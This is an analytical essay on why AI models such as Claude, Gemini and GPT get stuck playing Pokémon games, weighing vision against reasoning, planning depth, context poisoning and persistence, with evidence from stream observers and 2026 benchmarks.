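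Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a route-finding tool, a second copy of the same model with a specialised prompt. When the harness gave that copy the hideout floor as a single problem, it found the route at the first attempt. So the model could solve the maze, and it got stuck because it was playing a few moves at a time and kept heading back towards the nearby goal. But the tool worked from a text description of the map, and Google added that it could solve such puzzles only if the context was not too long.

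### Cause and effect in Cinnabar Mansion

Claude Opus 4.5 took 112,000 steps to find the key to the seventh gym in the mansion on Cinnabar Island. At 160 steps an hour, that is about a month, though Bradshaw and the friend call it a "multi-month" saga. Claude couldn't connect the switches it pressed with the barriers that had moved, and it kept making mistakes and writing them down. Bradshaw and the friend thought it looked like luck when Claude finally found the key.

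The puzzle is hard for a model that relies on notes. A note such as "the east corridor is blocked" is true for only one position of the switches. Unless the model also records the position, its notes soon contradict one another, and it can't tell which one applies. A switch may also move a barrier off screen, in which case the next screenshot doesn't show what changed. Nobody has tested whether these problems were the cause, but they would explain why Opus 4.5 did so much worse here than in the Safari Zone, where good notes and a disciplined search got it through fairly smoothly.

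Opus 4.5 also missed simpler connections. It never worked out that walking in front of a trainer starts a fight, and it treated these fights as random. Opus 4.7 understands the rule and can avoid trainers on the screen.

*OdysseyArena* (2026) studied this weakness in tasks where a model has to discover the rules by acting. Many models repeated invalid actions even after the environment had returned negative feedback, and the models that looped more succeeded less often. After an early period of exploration, extra turns brought most models almost no further success. Weaker models often did worse than random choices. Pokémon is more forgiving, because a player who wanders for long enough can stumble on the key, as Opus 4.5 apparently did.

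### Poisoned context and panic in Gemini

Google's own report on Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs of *Pokémon Blue* gives the fullest account of corrupted context. In *Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, he needs an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in *Blue*. Gemini had evidently learned about both versions in training and mixed them up. At several points it decided that it needed the Tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

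Google calls the general problem "context poisoning". The harness kept a list of Gemini's goals and a set of summaries, and repeatedly sent both to the model. Once several of these entries contained a false claim, correcting one left the others in place, and Gemini could pursue an impossible goal for a very long time. In one case it planned to walk into a house and out again to try to make a guard move. It sometimes let its whole team faint instead of walking out of an area, much as Claude had done in Mt. Moon. Google also found that a critic, which reviewed Gemini's play every 25 turns, sometimes caused these fixations.

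For the second run, the developer told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game and to ignore what it knew about events and item locations. Google reports that this prevented several hallucinations drawn from other games, though it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few critical points. The report gives no count of hallucinations in either run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

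"Agent panic" is Google's name for a different pattern. When the team's health was low or its moves were running out of uses, Gemini kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal or leave the dungeon at once. During these stretches it played visibly worse and sometimes stopped using its route-finding tool. Viewers on Twitch learned to recognise the pattern. The term describes Gemini's text and actions, and Google writes that the model "simulates" panic. The report shows only that the repeated reasoning and the worse play occurred together. A hard dungeon drains the team and makes route-finding harder, so the dungeon may have caused some of the decline.

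Several Claude models also set themselves back by using Dig to leave a cave when they were confused, which reset the puzzles they had already solved. Opus 4.7 never had a Pokémon that could learn Dig, and to make room in its bag, it threw away the item that teaches the move. One commenter on the 2026 post called this lucky. Another thought Dig would only have slowed it down, since it had good notes on the boulder puzzles and could solve them again efficiently.

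Gemini also escaped a trap that existed only because of its harness, so no walkthrough could have contained the way out. On a road where the slope pushes the player south, it landed on a square that a player can leave only by pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. After four hours of failed attempts, including using the move Dig, it used Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have visited before. This is one of the better-documented cases of a model trying different things until something worked.

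### Do newer models notice sooner?

Observers of the Claude stream have reported improvement over successive releases. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might act on a wrong guess for hours, while earlier models would go on "forever". Viewers of Opus 4.5 found that it more often noticed events repeating within its context and tried something else. Bradshaw and the friend thought that Opus 4.7, and probably Opus 4.6, were quicker still, but they called this "very difficult to quantify". They also found Opus 4.7 a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6.

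The step counts are consistent with improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 17,000 steps to get through Mt. Moon on its third run, and Opus 4.5 took about 1,000. But Opus 4.5 also had better vision, kept better notes and played on a changed harness, so the drop doesn't measure how quickly it recognised a loop. Hershey eventually removed the critic, a part of the harness meant to keep Claude from getting stuck, and Opus 4.7 finished the game without it, which also suggests that newer models are better at getting unstuck.

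Opus 4.7 could change course quickly without understanding what had gone wrong. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the key card. It gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back. The same habit slowed it down in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, where it had difficulty and left to fetch Flash, the move that lights up dark places for human players. The harness already marked the squares where Claude could walk, so Flash made no difference. The viewer who described this thought Claude should have kept going.

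A proper measurement would need a definition of a loop. *DeLoop* (2026) gives one for agents that use tool calls. It treats each step as a pair made up of the tool call, ignoring formatting differences, and its result. A step is a repeat if the same pair occurred earlier in the run, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs with at least one repeat. In one of its examples, an agent counting servers on a grid made the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it received the same coordinates each time.

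This definition would need changes to work for Pokémon. A player who steps back and forth in a corridor presses the same button in front of the same screen, so almost every playthrough would count as containing a loop. The definition could also miss the blackout strategy. Each blackout halves the player's money, which the harness reported at every step, so repeated blackouts might not look identical. A better measure might count returns to the same place with no new item, route or milestone in between. The accounts of the Pokémon streams contain no such count.

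Shorter tests provide better data on looping. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which asks models to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links, measured how often models looped and how often they recovered. On easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro looped 13% of the time and recovered in 62% of those cases, so it failed to escape a loop in about 5% of all easy tasks. On medium tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered more often. On the hardest tasks, most models almost never recovered and often returned to the same page six or more times. The highest recovery rates on those tasks were 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Gemini 3 Pro.

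*TIDE* (2026) found frequent looping in most of the agents it tested across five environments, along with signs of overconfidence. Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, and the Gemini and DeepSeek models hardly looped at all. Yet Gemini looped in some of the easy Wikipedia tasks and got stuck for hours in *Pokémon Blue*. Differences between the tasks may explain this. On *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, the same models that usually escaped loops on easy tasks seldom did on hard ones. Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern in Pokémon, getting through Mt. Moon quickly but then stalling for about a month in the mansion.

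## Is a model that gets stuck failing to reason or failing to see?

A model that misreads the screen can plan sensibly and still get stuck for a week. Getting stuck this way is poor evidence of how the model would plan in programming, where it reads text. If the model reads the screen correctly and still can't work out what to do, the same weakness will probably appear in other long tasks. Julian Togelius says in the NYU Tandon article that a language model playing a game has to start by understanding what the pixels mean. Viewers of the Claude stream disagree about whether misreading the screen was the problem at Claude's last major obstacle, the boulder puzzles in Victory Road.

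### The switches in Victory Road

Each switch in the cave looks like a circle on a floor tile. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes Opus 4.7's success there, where Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed, to better eyesight. It reports that the two older models couldn't see the switches and had to push the boulders blindly, and that Opus 4.6 began to doubt that there was a switch at all. Opus 4.7 could see the switches even without its new zoom tool.

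A viewer who commented on the post disagreed. As this viewer remembered it, Opus 4.6 noticed a tile that looked different from the rest and considered several explanations for it. It often took the tile for an item, and it tended to ignore items. At other times it dismissed the tile as "floor decoration". Now and then it thought of finding the right tile before pushing anything, but then got distracted by a ladder or some other square and went back to trying positions at random. The viewer called this mainly a failure of reasoning, because someone looking for a place to put a boulder should suspect the one walkable tile that looks different.

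| Evidence | If Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switch | If it saw the switch and dismissed it | What viewers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about the tile | Nothing, or random guesses | A description, then a wrong explanation | "Floor decoration", or an item |
| Where it pushed boulders | Everywhere, blindly | Sometimes straight to the tile | Mostly everywhere, occasionally on purpose |
| A note on what a switch looks like | No help | Helps with the next puzzle | It helped, until the model deleted it |
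| A later model with better vision | Solves the puzzles | May still dismiss the tile | Opus 4.7 saw the switches and finished |

The first three rows support the commenter. The note is the strongest evidence of the three, because a description of a switch can help only a model that can match it to something on the screen. All three rows rest on one viewer's memory, but the comment is probably better evidence on Opus 4.6 than the post, because the friend who wrote most of the post admits to not having followed that model's run closely. The comment is weaker evidence on Opus 4.5, because the viewer was less sure about that model. Neither the post nor the comment includes a count of how often each model mentioned the tile, but someone with recordings of the stream could make one.

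The last row is weak evidence, since Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in more than its vision. A model may also notice that a tile is different without seeing enough detail to recognise it, in which case both sides are partly right. The commenter acknowledged something similar, saying that a child who has got this far remembers what an item on the ground looks like and can rule it out, whereas Opus 4.6 had no such memory.

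Opus 4.7's trouble with one boulder puzzle was more clearly bad reasoning. Its notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

### Runs with more help and with less

The early wins by Gemini and GPT don't settle whether poor vision was holding Claude back. Their harnesses included maps, which spared them from reading the terrain off the screen but also recorded where they had been. That record would help a model with good vision and a bad memory just as much. Gemini may also have needed less help with vision, since Bradshaw and the friend thought that Claude only caught up in Opus 4.7 with the vision Gemini had had a year earlier.

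In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) gave models almost no help. They had seven models play ten Game Boy and PC games from the 1990s, three of which they kept secret. The models received raw screen images, a description of the controls and the goal, and a scratchpad for notes. A model's score on each game was the percentage of a walkthrough video completed by the furthest checkpoint it reached. The best two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48%. Each reached one checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8%, and scored zero on the other nine games.

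Slow reactions don't explain these scores. When the researchers paused three of the games while the model was thinking, the best score rose to 1.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that score came from reaching the same *Kirby* checkpoint as before, averaged over three games instead of ten, although on closer inspection all the models played somewhat better with the pauses. The interface doesn't explain the scores either, because a person could complete the first levels of several games with only the information that the models had.

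Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on *Pokémon Crystal* here, in the same month it finished *Pokémon Blue* on the Gemini stream. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues attribute the gap to the stream's tools, its overlays and the changes its developer made during the run. These helped with sight, route-finding and memory all at once, so we can't tell from the gap which of them the model lacked.

The researchers also describe several kinds of mistakes. In the shooter *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash fired all its ammunition at an enemy that was already dead, which is a plain misreading. GPT-4o, in the same game, overwrote its notes on where it had been and then travelled back and forth between the same areas, which is a failure of memory. In a *Zelda* game, every model observed that the exit was a door at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing down regardless of where the character was standing. The researchers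 call this a gap between knowing and doing, but a model that couldn't tell where its character stood would have behaved the same way.

Claude Fable 5's 2026 run of *FireRed* proved that screenshots contain enough information to finish a game of this kind. It doesn't show what held the older models back, because Fable 5 was better at both planning and vision and may also have remembered more of the game.

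### The same puzzle as a picture and as text

A better test keeps the task fixed and changes only the form in which the model receives it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, did this with Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Victory Road's boulder puzzles are a close relative. The researchers generated 225 levels and gave each to seven models both as an image and as a grid of text symbols, with otherwise identical instructions. They define the visual cost as

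visual cost = success rate with text − success rate with images.

These are the results for three of the models when they made up to three moves at a time and then saw the updated board:

| Model | Solved from images | Solved from text | Visual cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 84.0% | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 5.8% | 32.4% | 26.6 |

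GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash fail at planning rather than at reading the board. Any performance they lose by reading the board visually is too small to distinguish from zero, and 131 of their 140 failed attempts ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. GPT-6.1 also did worse as plans got longer. When it had to give its whole solution at once from text, it solved 77.3% of levels with one box and 53.3% of those with three.

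Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba, had trouble seeing. It named the row and column of a marked square correctly 83.3% of the time from text but only 23.3% from images. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the image raised its accuracy on images to 75.4%, so the model could recognise the squares but couldn't count them. The researchers then trained the part of the model that processes images on exercises in reading boards, and left the part that does the reasoning unchanged. The share of levels it solved from images rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. The same exercises didn't help a related model that couldn't apply the rules of the game even from text.

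Yet this model also failed 67.6% of the levels when given them as text, so it would have failed most of them even with perfect vision.

Poor planning can also hide poor vision. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to give its whole Sokoban solution at once, it scored only 7.6 points lower from images than from text, because it solved few levels either way. In simple mazes, where a wrong move does no lasting harm, the gap rose to 37.7 points. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger Qwen model. On the easiest puzzles, the model solved about 12% from images, roughly two-thirds fewer than from text. On the hardest, the results were similar because the puzzles were too difficult for it in either form. A model that fails a hard dungeon both with and without a text map may therefore still have poor vision.

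The Sokoban result for the strongest models may not carry over fully to Pokémon. GPT-6.1 located squares well on most boards, but its accuracy fell to 43.3% on maze boards with flat colours and no grid lines, and a Game Boy screen also lacks grid lines.

Visual errors may also cause some of the looping in long runs. In *VisGym* (2026), a collection of test environments for agents, replacing the image with a text description sharply reduced repeated actions in all but one of the tasks compared.

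*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) came closest to recreating the Victory Road problem. Its mazes contain gates that open when the player operates a switch, which appears as a circle on a tile. The models aren't told what any object does. Claude Opus 4.8 and two Chinese models made 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and solved none. In 38 of those attempts, the model stood on a working switch, where a single action would have opened the gate.

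The researchers read this as a failure to find out by experiment what an unfamiliar object does. The same models opened 15 doors with keys, which are the same colour as their doors. But a model can stand on a switch without having noticed it, and the researchers ran this test with images alone, knowing that was the hardest setting. In a trial on other mazes, the three models together solved 27 of 45 when they received a text description of the current state with the image, and 5 of 45 without it. No other change to the set-up mattered as much, and explaining how each object works made no real difference. The researchers concede that part of the gap may be perceptual and propose a text-only version to find out.

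Their record of Claude's reasoning is just as hard to interpret. Claude typically wrote 234 tokens of reasoning after a move that changed nothing, compared with 579 after a move that made progress. Claude may have failed to reconsider, or it may not have seen that nothing had changed and so had no reason to reconsider.

### Zooming in, and asking the model what it sees

Zooming in on part of a screenshot adds no information, because the pixels were already there. If it corrects a mistake, the model had misread the image. Opus 4.7 could tell which way the arrows pointed in the Rocket hideout once it had zoomed in, so sight was at least part of the problem in that puzzle. Opus 4.7 didn't need the zoom tool at Victory Road, so we can't use the tool to settle whether older models misread the screen there or reasoned badly.

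*VISTA* (2026) describes a harness with such a tool for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol used it to enlarge three small blocks about 13 times, and on another occasion to call up four earlier frames and rebuild a map after the board had reset. Showing the game at only twice its original size lowered the score, while showing it at 16 times cost more without raising the score. Once the picture is large enough, the remaining errors must come from something other than image size.

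A third method is to ask the model what it sees before asking it to act. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed models frames from old Atari games and asked them multiple-choice questions about what was on the screen, which way things were moving and what to do next. On the questions about what was on the screen, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61% or 65%, depending on how much it reasoned, the lowest of any model tested. Opus 4.6 is also the model that stalled at Victory Road, so this result independently supports Bradshaw and the friend, though it rests on only 20 questions about different games. Together with the commenter's account, it suggests that Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switch clearly enough to identify it, and then didn't reason well enough to test it.

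Fu and colleagues also had another model classify 100 turns in which GPT-5.4 had gone wrong. In 66 of them, GPT-5.4 had misjudged the state of the game, such as where an object was or how it was moving. In 15, it had the state largely right but chose a bad plan. The remaining 19 involved simple visual errors or something else. Atari games move fast, while Pokémon waits for the player, so bad plans probably make up a larger share of the errors in Pokémon.

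An apparent vision error can also come from the model's history. The researchers took 28 cases in which a model had misdescribed where things were and asked again. The model made such an error in 11 cases when given the full history of frames and text, but in only 3 when given just the current frame. Opus 4.5's long search for the way into Erika's gym fits this pattern.

qingze saw an extreme version in an early run with a small model. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and spent more than 1,800 turns believing the note over the live screen. qingze's prompt for Fable 5 therefore tells the model to treat its notes as guesses. It also tells the model to state what it sees before it says what it intends to do, and to compare each new screenshot with what it expected. With a record like that, a reader can check each stall for the point at which the description stopped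 matching the screen. The record isn't conclusive, because a model may write a description that plays no part in its choice of action.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) turns these comparisons into a general method. It takes the problems a model gets wrong and tests two changes separately. One gives the model better visual information but leaves the reasoning to it, and the other applies stronger reasoning to what the model itself perceived. The share of failures each change fixes measures how much the model could gain from better perception or better reasoning.

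Someone could do the same at Victory Road with a saved game. Opus 4.6 would start at the first boulder puzzle twice, once with its usual screenshots and once with an added line of text giving the position of a tile with a circle on it, without calling it a switch. If it pushed the boulder there only when given the text, poor sight was the main obstacle. If it still called the tile decoration, the commenter was right.

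## Do models plan ahead, and does persistence make up for poor plans?

A model that reads the screen correctly still has to decide what to do. In Pokémon it has to find its way through caves and do things in the right order, such as learning Surf before setting out for an island. It also has to keep working for weeks toward finishing the game, even during long stretches with no visible progress. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Gemini 2.5 Pro could plot a path through a large maze, yet it spent many hours looking for an item that isn't in its version of the game.

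### Finding a route

The best-documented route planning comes from the Gemini stream. Its route-finding tool, the second copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier, was prompted to simulate a path-finding algorithm in its reasoning and then check the path against a text version of the map. It had no conventional search program. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model often needed more than 100,000 tokens to do this. It found paths of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases up to 150.

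Long paths are hard to get right in one go because one wrong move can spoil everything after it. A model that chose each move correctly 99% of the time and never checked its work would complete a 50-move path about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 150-move path about 22% of the time. Gemini had instructions to check its work, which should improve those odds, but the 150-action path is a best case, and Google doesn't report how often the tool failed.

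Both the prompt and the underlying model mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, couldn't find paths of similar length and often missed simpler ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road without special help, then slowed down on the other two. The developer then added a second tool, which called the same model with a prompt explaining how boulders move and how to verify a solution. With this tool, Gemini solved some of these puzzles on the first attempt.

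Getting through a hard route takes a different skill from choosing an easy one. In its first run, Gemini reached Cinnabar Island by sea from the starting town. In its second, it went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor cave that Google considers probably the hardest dungeon in the game. Google counts this as an achievement, and it did take puzzle-solving skill, but a player trying to finish quickly would have taken the sea route.

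Controlled tests put the limit on planning lower than Gemini's longest paths suggest. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on box-pushing puzzles simplified to make keeping track of the board matter less. Performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves, and planning software helped only modestly. Monti and colleagues suspect a basic limit on how far ahead such models can plan. This is consistent with Google's figures, which are the longest paths the tool found, whereas a benchmark measures how often models succeed. Later models can probably plan further ahead. In the Sokoban tests described earlier, GPT-6.1 solved just over half of the three-box levels when it had to give the whole solution at once.

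### Writing a plan and acting on it

A model can also write out a long plan and then choose its next move without using it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. They chose the game partly because models are less likely to have memorised it than chess.

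Researchers had 27 models play one another and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves the player had considered, the replies it expected, and so on. On average, the models' deepest line of thought reached between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research found that people playing the same game looked 4 to 6 moves ahead. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the number of candidate moves.

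Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of the tree influenced the choice of move. They gave each board position *s* a score *h*(*s*), based on patterns such as three in a row, and assumed that a player values a position as

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) × *h*(*s*) + γ × (the value of the best position that can follow).

"Best" here means best for whoever moves next, so on the opponent's turn it is the position worst for the model. At γ = 1 the player relies entirely on the lookahead, and at γ = 0 it judges each move by how the board looks immediately afterwards. For every model, the γ that best matched its moves was close to zero. When the two extremes predicted different moves, only the γ = 0 prediction was right on 1,236 turns, and only the γ = 1 prediction was right on 512.

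The researchers also edited the reasoning of three models and had each one choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed on fewer than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered this rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

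This is unusually direct evidence, but it covers one game. The models with long public Pokémon runs are all closed, and the analysis excluded closed models because only summaries of their reasoning are available. The comparison with people is also loose, because earlier researchers inferred human lookahead from people's moves. Ignoring distant predictions may also be sensible if they are often wrong, which is one explanation Chen and colleagues offer.

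Gemini's trouble in the Rocket hideout looks similar. It couldn't solve a maze there a few moves at a time, but its route-finding tool solved it. The tool had to return a complete path, so it couldn't choose a move just because that move led towards the goal. This may be why it did better, though nobody has tested the explanation.

### Getting things in the right order

Many obstacles in Pokémon take several steps to prepare for. To use the move Cut, the player has to get it, catch a Pokémon that can learn it, put that Pokémon on the team and teach it Cut. In its first run, Gemini finished the ship quest to get Cut, then caught a Bellsprout to use it. Flash, which lights up dark caves, took longer because Gemini had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon, go back to a character who hands over the move, and fetch a Pikachu from storage to learn it. *Gemini 2.5* presents both as examples of long-horizon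 planning.

Claude Opus 4.5 once missed a step in such a chain. The Safari Zone contains the move Surf and a set of Gold Teeth, which the park's warden exchanges for Strength. Opus 4.5 took Surf but left the teeth on the ground nearby, although it had mentioned them earlier. This had no effect until the model needed Strength to push the boulders in Victory Road. By the time it realised it had to go back, it had finished the mansion on Cinnabar Island, so at least 112,000 steps had passed. It then found the teeth quickly by following its notes.

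Opus 4.5 already had a plan to trade the teeth to the warden for Strength, but it failed to connect that plan with an object in front of it. An observer who followed the run nevertheless called this a clear failure of long-term planning. Shortly before, in Silph Co., the same model had spent weeks treating items on the ground as worthless, so one false belief may explain both episodes.

We learn more about planning from the recovery. Opus 4.5 worked backwards from a missing move to an item it had passed weeks earlier, and went to get it. By contrast, in the run that Engadget describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never worked out that it had to talk to Bill and got stuck for good. The observer thought a dependency like the Gold Teeth would have stopped many earlier models entirely. Opus 4.5 was helped by its good notes on the area and by the game leaving the teeth where they were, neither of which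 a player can always count on.

To pick up the teeth on the first visit, Opus 4.5 would have had to pursue two aims at once, which viewers said it almost never did, even when it would have saved a trip. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in a game modelled on *Civilization*, where a player divides resources among six areas, including technology, city development and the military. Language-model agents tended to favour whatever was urgent, and they sacrificed city development first. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to having the model plan everything in one output from one ever-growing description of the game. The agent they built to avoid this had the highest average score and was the only one significantly ahead of all five rivals on city development.

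Opus 4.7 and Gemini both changed their preparation sensibly after a defeat. Opus 4.7 lost a close match to the player's rival, the final opponent, and then bought healing items and "revives", which bring back a fainted Pokémon. It used a revive in the deciding battle. After losing to Misty, the second gym leader, Gemini spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon whose types were strong against hers. It raised them by about 25 levels in total and won the rematch. Preparing before the first attempt would be better evidence of foresight, but a player has less reason to do that in a game where losing has minor consequences.

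### Keeping one goal for weeks

*Gemini 2.5* credits the model with "remarkable long-term task coherence". Google argues that the agent could change its goals at any time, yet generally followed them for as long as necessary. It met many smaller requirements along the way, recovered from real and imagined setbacks, and became champion.

Some of that coherence came from the harness. Its permanent instructions told Gemini that the aim was to beat the game. Gemini also wrote primary, secondary and tertiary goals, but it did not have to remember them, because the harness stored them and sent them back to the model, along with entries on matters such as contingency plans and team composition. The game also helped, because it records badges, which a player never loses, and blocks most roads until the player is ready for them. A player who knew the order of the gyms but remembered nothing of the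 past month could work out the next goal from the list of badges.

A fixed order of events gives little guidance to a player who has to discover it, as *GameBoyWorlds* illustrates. In *Pokémon Red*, an agent built on Gemini 3.6 Flash planned on the first frame to walk out of town, because doing so triggers a meeting with Professor Oak. Nothing on the screen indicated this. The researchers then tried the same agent in *Pokémon Brown*, a little-documented fan-made game where the player meets the professor in the next town to the south. In its first 100 steps, the agent went in and out of houses and talked to people but never tried to leave town. It then got stuck in a loop. *Brown* has a fixed story too, but the agent didn't know it. A hundred steps is a short trial and Flash is a smaller model, so this doesn't show that a stronger model would fail.

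Gemini's training for Misty is better evidence of coherence, because none of those battles advanced the story. Gemini took about 131 turns an hour on its first full run, which would be about 3,100 turns in 24 hours. The harness replaced the detailed history with a summary every 100 turns, so the aim of beating Misty would have had to last through about 30 summaries. The summaries and goal entries evidently preserved that aim, but the model still had to judge, each time it read them, that more training was worthwhile.

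But the same ability kept Gemini looking for the Tea, because its goals and summaries preserved false aims as well as true ones. Staying on a goal is useful only if the model can also tell when the goal is wrong. Finishing the game is weak evidence that it can, because a player can spend hundreds of hours on bad goals and still win.

### What persistence bought, and at what price

The observer who called the Gold Teeth a planning failure thought that persistence explained most of Opus 4.5's progress over 230,000 steps. Viewers had repeatedly declared the run doomed and asked the developer to step in, and each time Claude eventually stumbled on the answer. The observer argued that a person with the same weaknesses would have given up long before.

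It is less clear that the persistence was Claude's. Hershey's harness always prompts the model for another action, so it keeps playing unless someone stops the program. The harness also clears old history, so Claude can rarely see much evidence that it has been in the same building for two weeks. Viewers suggested that this is why it doesn't get bored. One of them had watched Claude move one square up, think for a long time and move one square down, where a person would have explored in every direction, and wondered whether something like boredom would help.

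Tasks that let an agent decide when to stop are a better test of persistence. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of distinct, valid items from software repositories, and a separate program checked the count. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks, but at 100 items only three of nine attempts succeeded in each condition. The individual items were no harder in the longer tasks, so Cai and colleagues conclude that keeping an accurate count and stopping only when the work is complete is a separate ability from doing the work. A Pokémon harness largely removes the need for that ability, since the agent cannot end the run by declaring the game finished.

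Opus 4.6 needed about 85% fewer steps than Opus 4.5 to reach Victory Road, so a somewhat better player could have avoided most of Opus 4.5's steps. At $30 per 2,000 steps, the rate that the anonymous *Research Notes* gave for its own runs in 2025, 230,000 steps would cost about $3,450. Neither model got through Victory Road. Opus 4.6 failed to recognise a switch there, and months of further play did not make up for it.

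Opus 4.5 didn't always persist, either. It got into Erika's gym only after giving up and coming back later. A critic could argue from the whole record that the game rewards mere endurance. Games that a player can lose offer a way to check this.

### Repeating, varying and switching

A model can persist by repeating the same attempt, trying something different at the same obstacle, or leaving to work on another part of the game, and these behaviours help under different conditions.

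| What the model does | When it pays | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the attempt | Chance affects the result | Gemini catching an Abra | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's blackouts at Mt. Moon |
| Varies the attempt | The answer is among the options, and the model records what it has tried | Opus 4.6's first boulder puzzle | Opus 4.5 in Silph Co. |
| Switches to another task | The other task supplies something missing, or clears a wrong idea from the context | Opus 4.5 leaving Erika's gym | Opus 4.7's trip for Flash |

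Repeating a plan makes sense when luck affects the result. Abra, a Pokémon, usually teleports out of a battle before the player can catch it. Gemini planned to paralyse it first, which makes escape less likely and capture easier, and the plan worked after several tries. The earlier failures didn't mean the plan was bad. At Mt. Moon, luck could not have helped Claude, because fainting always took it back to the wrong side of the cave.

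Trying different options works best when the model keeps a record of what it has tried. Suppose a boulder puzzle has 40 possible squares and one holds the switch. A model that crosses off each square it tries needs 20.5 attempts on average. A model that picks at random and forgets its earlier attempts needs 40 on average, and may need many more. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle by trying every square, but later puzzles had more squares to try. In Silph Co., varying the search didn't help Opus 4.5 for weeks, because it searched different floors but kept the belief that ruled out the key card.

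Gemini's visits to the Safari Zone show how a record can make failed attempts useful. Each visit costs 500 units of the game's money and ends after 500 steps, and getting the two moves requires crossing four connected maps. Gemini needed 17 visits on its first run and 5 on its second. The harness stored every square that Gemini explored, so an unsuccessful visit still improved its map for the next one. The model and the harness also changed between runs, so the drop may have other causes.

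Whether to switch depends on a comparison of costs. Let *R* be the number of steps the model would still need if it stayed, *T* the travel there and back, *D* any extra work that the game doesn't require, and *R′* the steps it would need at the obstacle after returning. Leaving pays if

*T* + *D* + *R′* < *R*.

At Erika's gym, *R* was large because Opus 4.5 had been circling for days with the wrong idea. It left for the Rocket hideout, which it had to complete anyway, so *D* was zero. When it returned, *R′* was close to zero. Opus 4.7 left its cave to get Flash, but the move made no difference there, so *R′* equaled *R* and the trip was wasted. Using Dig to leave Victory Road is worse, because the puzzles reset and *R′* can be larger than *R*. A model can't know these numbers in advance, but it can consider whether anything outside the dungeon would help it inside.

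Opus 4.7 often didn't seem to make that distinction. One viewer found that when it ran into difficulty, it would leave a dungeon it was capable of finishing, do something else and come back later. The order of its milestones shows that it completed other tasks between entering a dungeon and leaving it for the last time more often than other Claude runs did. The viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it took fewer steps. The same readiness to try something else was an advantage inside a puzzle. Another viewer thought Opus 4.7 was slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6, and nobody has published a count that would settle the disagreement.

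*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of stubbornness with a game adapted from earlier research. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and on each turn accepts an offer of some number of one animal. Switching to a different animal empties the net, but the offers shift over time, so switching is often the better choice. The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to stay or switch. This "indifference point" is zero for a perfect player, and a positive value means the player holds on too long.

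People hold on too long in the fishing game. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3 32B did so to about the same degree, while the other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 so rarely abandoned its first choice that its indifference point was theoretically infinite. It was also one of the models that got no further than three badges on the Claude stream. The two results may be related, but the fishing game gives the player all the relevant numbers as text, and the researchers ran each model only 40 times. Opus 4.7's habits suggest that a model can also give up too early.

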